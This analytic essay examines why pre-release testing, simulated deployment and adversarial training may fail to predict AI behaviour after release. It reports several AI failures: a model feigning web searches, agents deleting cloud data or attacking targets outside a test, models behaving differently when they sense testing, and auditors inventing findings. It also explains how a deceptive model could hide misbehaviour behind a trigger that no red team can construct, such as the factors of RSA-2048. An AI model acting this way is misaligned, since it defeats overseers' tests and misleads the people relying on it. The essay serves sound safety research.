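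The proof starts from the fact that, on the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate on the source plus ½*d*. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these terms gives the bound.

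For the payment assistant, *S* is the invoices that clerks checked and *T* is the invoices that the other AI system checks. "Pay what is approved" makes no errors on *S*, so the first term is zero. "Pay what is owed" makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is also zero. Only the divergence term remains. The two rules never disagree on *S*, so if they disagree on a tenth of *T*, ½*d* is at least a tenth. In general, the divergence is large when two candidate goals agree before deployment and often disagree after it, which is when developers most need a guarantee.

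The bound is usually looser than this, because *d* depends on the worst pair of rules and not only on the pair that matters. A large neural network can represent both "pay what is owed" and "pay what is owed, except on invoices in the new typeface, where you do the reverse". If every invoice in deployment uses the new typeface, these two rules agree on all of *S* and disagree on all of *T*. Then ½*d* equals 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error rate will not exceed 100%. Yet the change of typeface is harmless to an assistant that has learned either of the two plausible goals. The bound is as uninformative for this harmless shift as for a dangerous one, so a large value is no evidence that a system will fail.

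Ben-David and colleagues designed their measure, *d*, so that one can estimate it in practice without knowing any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring its accuracy. For simple classes of rules, the estimate can be informative. But the method needs a sample of target inputs, which the spam filter's owner can get from the new user's mailbox and an AI developer does not have before release. Developers also have to assume that λ is small, because its value depends on correct answers for the target.

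### Sampling the deployment distribution in advance

A developer could instead try to make the shift small by testing on inputs very like those the system will meet. In the strongest attempt so far, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replay real conversations through an unreleased model.

Researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying information. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point, called the *prefix*, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for previously unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model then checks each reply for 20 known kinds, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies that show each kind is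 the forecast of how common it will be after release. Once the model is public, the researchers run the same grading model on real traffic to check the forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of "challenging prompts" on which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at cases where the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test showed no change, although the real rate more than doubled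 or more than halved at every release. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that a test made of hard prompts can poorly predict how models behave in ordinary use.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, and across 60 combinations of category and release, its predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an earlier summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. With GPT-5.4, for example, disallowed sexual content appeared about 110 times per 100,000 replies and disallowed self-harm content about 4 times. A forecast that ranked the categories correctly would score well even without predicting any change.

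Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with a baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They had revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The simulation's forecasts were closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, so the result did not support the preregistered hypothesis. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to forecast these categories, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones they will be.

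The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behaviour had appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit did detect it when they later simulated that release. They regard this as limited evidence that the audit can find new problems, since it is a single case of a fairly common behaviour.

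To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own deployment. The model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference between those replies and the real ones comes from the test set-up and is called *environment error*. *Prefix error* is the difference between GPT-5.4's results on its own prefixes and on prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment. The largest misses, including calculator hacking, came mainly from environment error. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they sampled replies through different software from that used in production, and they have since fixed this.

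The researchers find this encouraging because engineers can improve a test set-up more easily than they can predict what users will do. It is also a warning, since a flaw in the set-up apparently hid about 95% of the calculator hacking even though the conversations were real. The small prefix error applies only to a mild shift, between successive versions of one chat product a few months apart. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, even though these were also ordinary chatbot conversations.

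### Agents, rare failures and new abilities

Agents are harder to simulate because their inputs include whatever their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra material, this figure was only 11.6%.

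OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a later use of the method. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI presents these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

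The simulated tasks were also still somewhat distinguishable from real ones. In the earlier chat study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost all conventional test items as tests. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may come from differences between models. On tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so test awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

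A model can also have a low average failure rate and still fail often under a particular condition. Serious flags appeared in 0.06% of Astra's simulated coding tasks. For the same system card, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, much like the incident with Claude Mythos 5. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so its rate in a real one could differ. Still, a developer's overall average depends heavily on how often such a condition occurs in the sample, and employees' coding tasks may rarely include it.

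Even highly realistic simulations can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion. Researchers can oversample risky conversations and then correct for the bias, but Williams and colleagues leave this to future work.

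Even real traffic allows only a modest guarantee. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. A kind that occurred once in 35,000 replies would be expected to appear about 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They can therefore rule out with 95% confidence any new kind that occurs at least once in 35,000 replies, provided that no more than ten new kinds exist and that the audit catches any that appears ten times or more. This is an average-case guarantee about the deployment distribution, but they could obtain it only after deployment had begun.

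The most important limit for premise 2 is a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model can use tools that the old one lacked, people will give it new kinds of tasks that no sample of old conversations contains. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to such changes. A change in the model's surroundings has the same effect. Replaying every invoice from the previous year, even in a perfect copy of the office software, would not have exposed the payment assistant's proxy goal, because clerks had checked all of those invoices.

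### Why safety may carry over less well than skill

Developers can often see that a model's skill extends from known tasks to similar new ones. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives a reason why its safety may not extend as far, even when the model has learned to be safe on every training task. This matters to developers who cannot sample future tasks and might hope to rely on good behaviour on known ones instead.

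The argument is about how sharply the right behaviour changes with the task. A quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) that ignores obstacles flies almost straight to its target, so moving the target slightly changes the path slightly. If it has to avoid a forbidden zone, the same small move may switch the best route from one side of the zone to the other. Knowing the safe route to one target then gives less information about the safe route to a nearby target.

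A *Lipschitz constant* measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest number *L* such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than *L* times that amount. Functions with a large *L* are generally harder to learn from examples. The paper analyses a standard problem in control theory, in which a task specifies how much each kind of deviation costs and the solution is a controller, a rule for choosing actions. It compares the best controller for normal conditions, *K*_unsafe, with the best controller against worst-case disturbances, *K*_safe. Under certain technical conditions,

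Lip(*K*_safe) ≥ *c* · Lip(*K*_unsafe)

where *c* depends on the system under control. In words, the safe solution can be far more sensitive to the task than the solution that ignores safety, because *c* can be arbitrarily large. For some systems, however, *c* is below 1, and the theorem then does not show that safety is harder. In simulations, the estimated constant for the safe controller was consistently the larger of the two, even where the theorem's conditions did not hold.

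Three experiments test whether this matters in practice. In each, agents learned by imitating either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. The researchers then measured how far each agent's actions differed from its own teacher's, on both the training tasks and new ones. The first experiment used the control problem. The second used a simulated quadcopter, with one safe teacher that avoided forbidden zones and another that coped with disturbing forces. In the third, a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, learned from GPT-5.2 to handle customer records. The safe teacher, for example, notified the user before saving personal information and warned about invalid email addresses.

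| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Control problem | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids zones) | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (handles disturbances) | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

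The language model's results are the most relevant to current AI systems. It imitated the teacher that ignored safety almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, while its error with the safe teacher rose by more than half. This gap between the teachers is much smaller than in the other two experiments. In a version of the control experiment with unlimited training data, the agent matched both teachers perfectly on the training tasks, but on new tasks its error was still 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the other. More examples of the same tasks would therefore not have closed the gap in the control experiment.

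These errors measure distance from a teacher, not how often the quadcopter entered a forbidden zone or the language model mishandled personal data. The paper also studies only imitation, whereas the SIGMA and OpenAI experiments, in which safety partly carried over, used reinforcement learning. Even so, a developer who tested the customer-records agent only for skill on new tasks would have seen nearly the same performance as in training and had no reason to suspect that safe behaviour had declined.

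## What adversarial training covers

An average over sampled inputs reveals little about rare failures, so developers also look for those failures directly. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that cause them. An input that would appear once in ten million conversations can enter training on the first day if the adversary tries it. Premise 3 is that this evidence supports conclusions only about inputs that the adversary could produce. How serious this limit is depends on why the adversary could not produce other inputs.

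### The training loop and its objective

Let *f* be a model, *X* the input set, and *L*(*f*, *x*) a loss that is high when the model fails on input *x*. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss over sampled inputs small. Adversarial training has a different objective:

min_f max_{x ∈ X} *L*(*f*, *x*)

In the inner part, the adversary searches *X* for the input on which the current model does worst, and in the outer part, the developers retrain the model on that input.

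This looks like a worst-case guarantee because the objective contains no probabilities. If the developers solved it exactly and the largest loss was below the failure threshold, no input in *X* would make the model fail. A distribution shift within *X* would change only how often each input occurred, so it could do no harm.

In practice, the adversary examines only a subset *A* of the inputs *X*. The largest loss on *A* cannot exceed the largest loss on *X* and may be much smaller, so the search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Proving a worst-case property requires an upper bound, such as a certificate that no bad input exists. A single failure refutes the property, but finding none shows only that *A* contains no failures.

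In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research tried the method on a simple language task, as a testbed for building systems that avoid even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. The researchers attacked a classifier with difficult examples that people wrote unaided, software paraphrases of examples that had already fooled it, and text that people rewrote with the help of tools. Training on these examples did not reduce the classifier's performance on ordinary data. The paper states that the method gives the model an incentive to avoid catastrophic failures if the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs.

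### Why a bad input can escape the search

The simplest reason adversarial training misses failures is that the search is too weak. Suppose each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before. Ten times the budget then uncovers only three or four more kinds. If users try a thousand times as many inputs as the red team did, they will run into about ten kinds that the red team missed.

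Better adversaries help with this. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier attempts had failed because the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations gave better results, and including models with no planted behaviour kept false alarms low.

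The auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 but was still only 14.0, and a model that recognizes an artificial investigation may behave better in it than in real use. Rosu and Wang also cite an earlier benchmark on which production auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them. An auditor that trains on planted behaviours gets practice only at finding behaviours that somebody has already thought of.

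A harder problem arises when a model can recognize an input that no adversary can construct. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. The model can check for them with a single multiplication, but the adversary would have to factorize the number to trigger the bad behaviour. Someone may well publish the factors eventually, and the model could then encounter them in ordinary text.

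The same holds for any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. The essay's other example is a date later than any in the training data. A tester can type a false date at the top of a document, but nobody can yet write the correct news, prices and software versions that a model might check for.

The RSA-2048 case shows what is possible and is not a forecast. It requires a model that intends to deceive its developers and has chosen a suitable condition for misbehaving. A similar gap could arise without deceit. Suppose every test invoice carries a dummy digital signature, while real invoices carry signatures from a bank. The payment assistant can verify a bank's signature, but a red team cannot forge one. Without the bank's help, the team therefore cannot test how the assistant treats an invoice with a valid signature.

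Relaxed adversarial training is a proposed solution to this problem, in which the adversary only has to describe a triggering situation, not construct it. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary could prove that a triggering input exists, because the number is known not to be prime. But a deceptive model could instead choose a condition that might be impossible to satisfy, and the adversary could not then prove that any triggering input exists.

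Nobody can sample conditions that do not exist yet, such as the mistakes of software that another company has yet to write or the tactics of future AI systems. Conditions may also concern the model itself. The essay describes a model that behaves well only because it has not had enough time to think, or enough information about its situation, to see that behaving differently would serve its goal better. Overseers would then have to rule out bad behaviour in every situation the model might later reach, and other AI systems might seek out the situations in which it behaves badly.

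A weak search misses failures that developers could have found before release, and more money and imagination will uncover more of them. Distribution shift is a separate problem only when deployment involves something that nobody could have produced earlier, because it was too hard to construct or did not exist yet. By this standard, the payment assistant's failure was mainly a failure of search, even though a change in deployment exposed it.

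### Sampling levels and the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use two theorems and a set of maze experiments to show what adversarial training can achieve when the adversary can produce distinguishing inputs.

A *level* is one version of an environment. In the mazes, it is one layout of walls with a starting point and a position for the cheese. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than *C*. Training on a non-distinguishing level cannot discourage a model from pursuing the proxy goal optimally, because doing so earns full reward.

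A share α of the training levels is *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment the share rises to β. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The researchers also assume that training is imperfect and returns some policy whose performance is within ε of the best possible.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes expected return over a fixed distribution of levels. Returns range from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, training can produce a policy that, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than β*C* short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

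The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and loses more than *C* on each distinguishing level. In training, it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is small enough to count as near-optimal. In deployment, it loses more than *C* on a share β of the levels. For example, if ε is 0.01, α is 0.005, β is 0.9 and *C* is 0.5, the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average in training but more than 0.45 below it in deployment.

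The theorem shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely, and it doesn't address which of the near-optimal policies a real training method would tend to produce. It does extend the argument from cases where distinguishing inputs are absent before release to cases where they are present but too rare to affect an average much.

### Choosing levels by regret

The second theorem concerns an adversary that chooses levels according to *regret*. Regret is the difference between the best return that any policy could achieve on a level and the return that the current policy achieves. If *V*(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, its regret there is

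*G*(π; θ) = max_π′ *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

For each policy, the adversary picks the distribution of levels with the highest average regret, and the goal of training is to find a policy that minimizes this maximum. This objective is called *minimax expected regret*. A policy that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary will concentrate on those levels.

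The theorem is that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the minimum, its return on the deployment distribution is within ε of the best possible, whatever that distribution is. The bound does not depend on the shares α and β. The proof assumes that a policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy could then act optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret is at most ε on any distribution of levels.

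Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax optimum, so developers who want protection against every shift among these levels need a policy close to that optimum. If the adversary falls slightly short of the maximum regret, the guarantee weakens by at most the shortfall.

The guarantee can weaken much more if the policy lacks relevant information. Suppose the payment assistant has no access to delivery records, and two invoices look identical although the company owes only one of them, so no policy can handle both correctly. The adversary can keep choosing such pairs, on which some regret is unavoidable, and training then doesn't reward the policy for bringing regret in deployment below that level.

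The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only distributions over a specified set of levels, which the adversary searches. The guarantee holds however often each of these levels appears at deployment, but the theorem gives no guarantee if deployment includes levels outside the set.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an adversary that simply looks for levels with low returns can fail when some levels allow only a low return, because training then gives the agent no incentive to do better on other levels. In their experiments, for most training distributions, about 80% of the levels stored by such adversaries were mazes in which the cheese was unreachable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, apparently because they almost never received any reward to learn from. An unsolvable maze has zero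 regret, so an adversary that looks for high regret and measures it correctly would not favor it.

### The maze experiments

The experiments use three mazes with a simulated mouse as the agent. In the first, the mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. The second has cheese on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that has learned to pursue keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

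The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. Agents that failed generally still pursued the proxy goal competently, so the failure was goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

With random sampling from the fixed distribution, agents learned the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that was enough to change the agent's behaviour in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The threshold in the dish maze also depended on how the input encoded the objects. The standard version encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. With the dish encoded only once, random sampling worked fairly well even with very few distinguishing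 levels.

Longer training was a poor substitute for more distinguishing levels. In the dish maze, when 0.1% of training levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling still gave worse results than most of the regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

The researchers tested two regret-based adversaries. One samples levels from the training distribution, stores those with the highest estimated regret and replays them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls or the mouse but not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. The researchers removed this restriction in a further experiment.

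| How the method chooses levels | Can it create the first distinguishing level? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No | Needs about 1% to 10% distinguishing levels |
| Replay of high-regret levels | No | Needs fewer in most cases; 1% is enough in the corner maze |
| Replay with restricted edits | No | With exact regret, works at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001% |
| Replay with unrestricted edits | Yes | Works even when the training distribution contains none |

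Theorem 2 holds regardless of α, but the first two regret-based adversaries in the table did worse as α fell. An adversary that can only replay sampled levels can't use a distinguishing level until it has sampled one. ACCEL with restricted edits needs to encounter only a few distinguishing levels, because it can then make many similar copies, but it can't make them without a first example. When the edits could move the cheese to any position, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, training succeeded even at α = 0.

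The results also depended on how regret was estimated. The exact version used an algorithm that solved each maze to find the best possible return. Developers seldom have such a solver, so the researchers also tried an estimate based on the best score the agent had achieved on that level. In the key maze, the agent rarely got a high score by chance when chests were scarce, so this estimate understated the importance of the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

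Even the successful results are averages over 256 test levels, so they don't establish worst-case performance. When the researchers moved the cheese around one maze, some agents failed at certain positions despite succeeding at nearby ones.

### What the protection depends on

The experiments make premise 3 more precise. A model's protection depends on the adversary's ability to generate distinguishing inputs, which may have little to do with how often those inputs occur in the original training distribution. At α = 0, unrestricted edits succeeded because the researchers had let the adversary change the position of the cheese. They did not have to tell it that the corner was a proxy, but they did have to include the relevant feature among those it could vary.

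This is encouraging for the payment assistant. An adversary that could vary the approval, the invoice and the delivery record independently would soon find approved invoices for goods that never arrived. But if clerks' approvals were a fixed part of the simulation, it might never find one.

The method also needs a correct reward on the levels that the adversary generates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. Suppose the assistant's developers had calculated its reward by looking up approvals, which is reliable unless a clerk makes a mistake. If a clerk approved a forged invoice, paying it would earn full reward. The adversary would measure no regret on that invoice and would not select it, and any training on it would strengthen the wrong goal.

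The researchers do not claim to cover the case where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. They suggest that this case may need other assumptions, such as that the agent can detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

### Stronger adversaries and learned simulators

These limits may recede as AI improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue similarly that a more capable AI system should also be a more capable adversary, better at finding or constructing rare situations in which another system has high regret. Learned simulators could also supply a far wider range of situations than hand-built environments do. The adversary might then generate the careless approval system during training, before anyone installs it.

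This reply is persuasive when the problem is a weak search, and it may partly work for conditions that do not exist yet. The simulator only has to include situations that separate the two goals in the same way those conditions would, as a forged stamp does for the payment assistant, so it does not have to predict the future exactly. A stronger adversary helps less with RSA-2048, because it would have to factor the number.

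Developers can't easily tell whether the simulator has done enough. OpenAI's simulation of software tools was convincing only when it had copies of the code and records of past tool responses. No such records exist for situations nobody has observed, so developers have to trust the simulator's predictions about them without being able to check them.

If nobody can construct the situation, or if running the model in it would be too dangerous, developers also need to predict the model's behaviour. They could train one system to forecast what the model would do, use a second to judge whether the forecast shows a failure, and penalize the model accordingly. But a forecasting system that is accurate wherever people can check and predicts good behaviour everywhere else would fit the available data as well as one that is accurate everywhere. The forecasting system therefore has the same problem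 as the model it was supposed to test. If its forecasts were accurate only where people could check them, training would reward the model for reassuring forecasts elsewhere, whatever it would really do.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets out what the overseer would have to estimate. For a given condition, the chance that it leads to unacceptable behaviour in deployment is

P(condition arises) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given the condition)

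An overseer needs well-calibrated estimates of both factors, meaning that events it considers 1% likely should happen about 1% of the time. Estimating the first factor requires a good model of the deployment distribution. Estimating the second is harder because the overseer may have no way to sample situations that meet the condition.

The essay gives some reasons for hope. The overseer can remain unsure about most conditions if it can still bring the product of the two factors down to an acceptable level. It can ignore conditions the model cannot detect, since these should not change the model's behaviour. And if the overseer is a strengthened version of the model, it should be able to detect every condition the model can.

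That last suggestion is risky because an overseer built from a deceptive model may be deceptive too. Detailed knowledge of how deployment differs from training would also help such a model choose when to misbehave. The essay's proposed remedy is to use an earlier, trusted version of the model as the overseer, find the point in training at which unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and retrain from just before it. This could work if problems develop slowly enough for the earlier version to recognize them, but it makes the guarantee depend on trust in the overseer, which no search over inputs can provide.

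### What more varied training may select for

A wider range of training situations can eliminate proxies such as "go to the corner", but *reward-seeking* may survive all of them. A reward-seeking model works out how it will be graded and does whatever will get a high grade. When the grade is correct, this leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal, so correctly graded adversarial inputs can't distinguish the two goals, however varied the inputs are. The goals lead to different behaviour only where the grade is wrong or the model believes that nobody is grading it.

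The essay *Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis that variety in training environments might even favour such a goal, and shows how this could happen in a simplified model. On each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about its reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and whichever earns more reward becomes more common. The task-specific skill can easily prevail when there is only one environment. When there are many, practice at reasoning about reward in one may also help in others, while a trick for one maze may be useless in the next. Given enough environments, reward-seeking can then come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, though the rarer it is initially, the more environments it needs.

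The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills do. The essay describes several of its simplifications as unrealistic, including the assumption that improving a local skill does not help reward-seeking attempts. One reader objected that reward-seeking has its own drawback and may depend on local skill, in which case training might just develop the local skill further. A reward-seeking model also need not behave badly after release, since it might try to do what a good grader would have approved.

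*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The paper argues that such measurements provide a shared basis for testing arguments that are still mostly qualitative.

A trait can spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated system. The researchers kept the reward function fixed and varied how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

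Evidence from large language models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers expected reward-seeking to grow because following the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. But the study compares amounts of training rather than variety, so it does not test the hypothesis about varied environments.

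In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking, though one negative result on a different model does not overturn the finding for o3.

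## Counting two pieces of evidence that can fail for one reason

Suppose a model has a good average record and its red team has stopped finding failures, and suppose each kind of evidence is wrong one time in ten. Both are wrong together one time in a hundred only if they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The four premises give a reason to doubt that they do. Engineers who build safety-critical systems faced the same problem decades ago and worked out how large the error from assuming independence can be.

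### Common-cause failure

A nuclear plant has spare pumps, valves and generators so that one breakdown does not disable a safety system. A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause makes several of these redundant parts fail while the plant needs them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that the cause must reach the parts through a *coupling factor*, a condition that exposes more than one part to the cause. If faulty maintenance instructions disable two valves, the coupling factor is that technicians use the same instructions for both.

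Parts that share a cause of failure need not break in the same way. In one of the NRC's examples, poor control of procedures leads to a wrongly set switch on one valve, and the same weakness could lead to badly installed packing (a seal) on another. An inspector who finds the second valve's switch correctly set has therefore not ruled out a common-cause failure. When the NRC estimates the risk such a weakness created, it still counts the increased chance of joint failure even if the second part passed a test.

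Using different kinds of equipment helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a 1998 event in which the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of a plant's backup water system.

Average-case testing and adversarial training also work differently, but both rely on pre-deployment inputs, and this is the coupling factor.

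### Why separate teams fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program without communicating. In this method, called *N-version programming*, a computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. Because the teams worked independently, it seemed that their programs would fail independently too. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independently written programs need not fail independently.

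Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given task. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them that fail on input *x*, which measures how difficult that input is. Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. The chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Users supply inputs at random, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(*X*)² over the inputs *X* that occur in use:

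P(both fail) = E[θ(*X*)²] = (E[θ(*X*)])² + Var(θ(*X*))

The second equality follows from the definition of variance. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities gives only the squared mean and omits the variance, which is positive unless all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never met.

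Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs:

| Input | Share of use | Share of programs that fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003% of uses, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the second program fails on it too about 64% of the time. Adding the second program therefore reduces failures by only about a third.

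The same pattern appears in defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) reports that the difficulty of eliciting each harmful behaviour from the undefended model accounted for 71% of the association between the failures of different defences.

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance:

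P(both fail) = E[θ_A(*X*)] E[θ_B(*X*)] + Cov(θ_A(*X*), θ_B(*X*))

The covariance can be negative if each safeguard is strong where the other is weak, and the two then fail together less often than independent safeguards would. Suppose half of all problems are geometry and half are algebra. Method A produces programs that fail on a fifth of the geometry problems and no others, and method B produces programs that fail on a fifth of the algebra problems and no others. Each program fails on a tenth of all problems, so multiplying the two rates predicts a joint failure rate of 1%, but the true rate is zero.

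Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They cite one data set in which it was negative, but call the case rather contrived. They also warn that a very different second method may be so much less reliable than the first that one program from each method does worse than two programs from the better method.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

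John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence task. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

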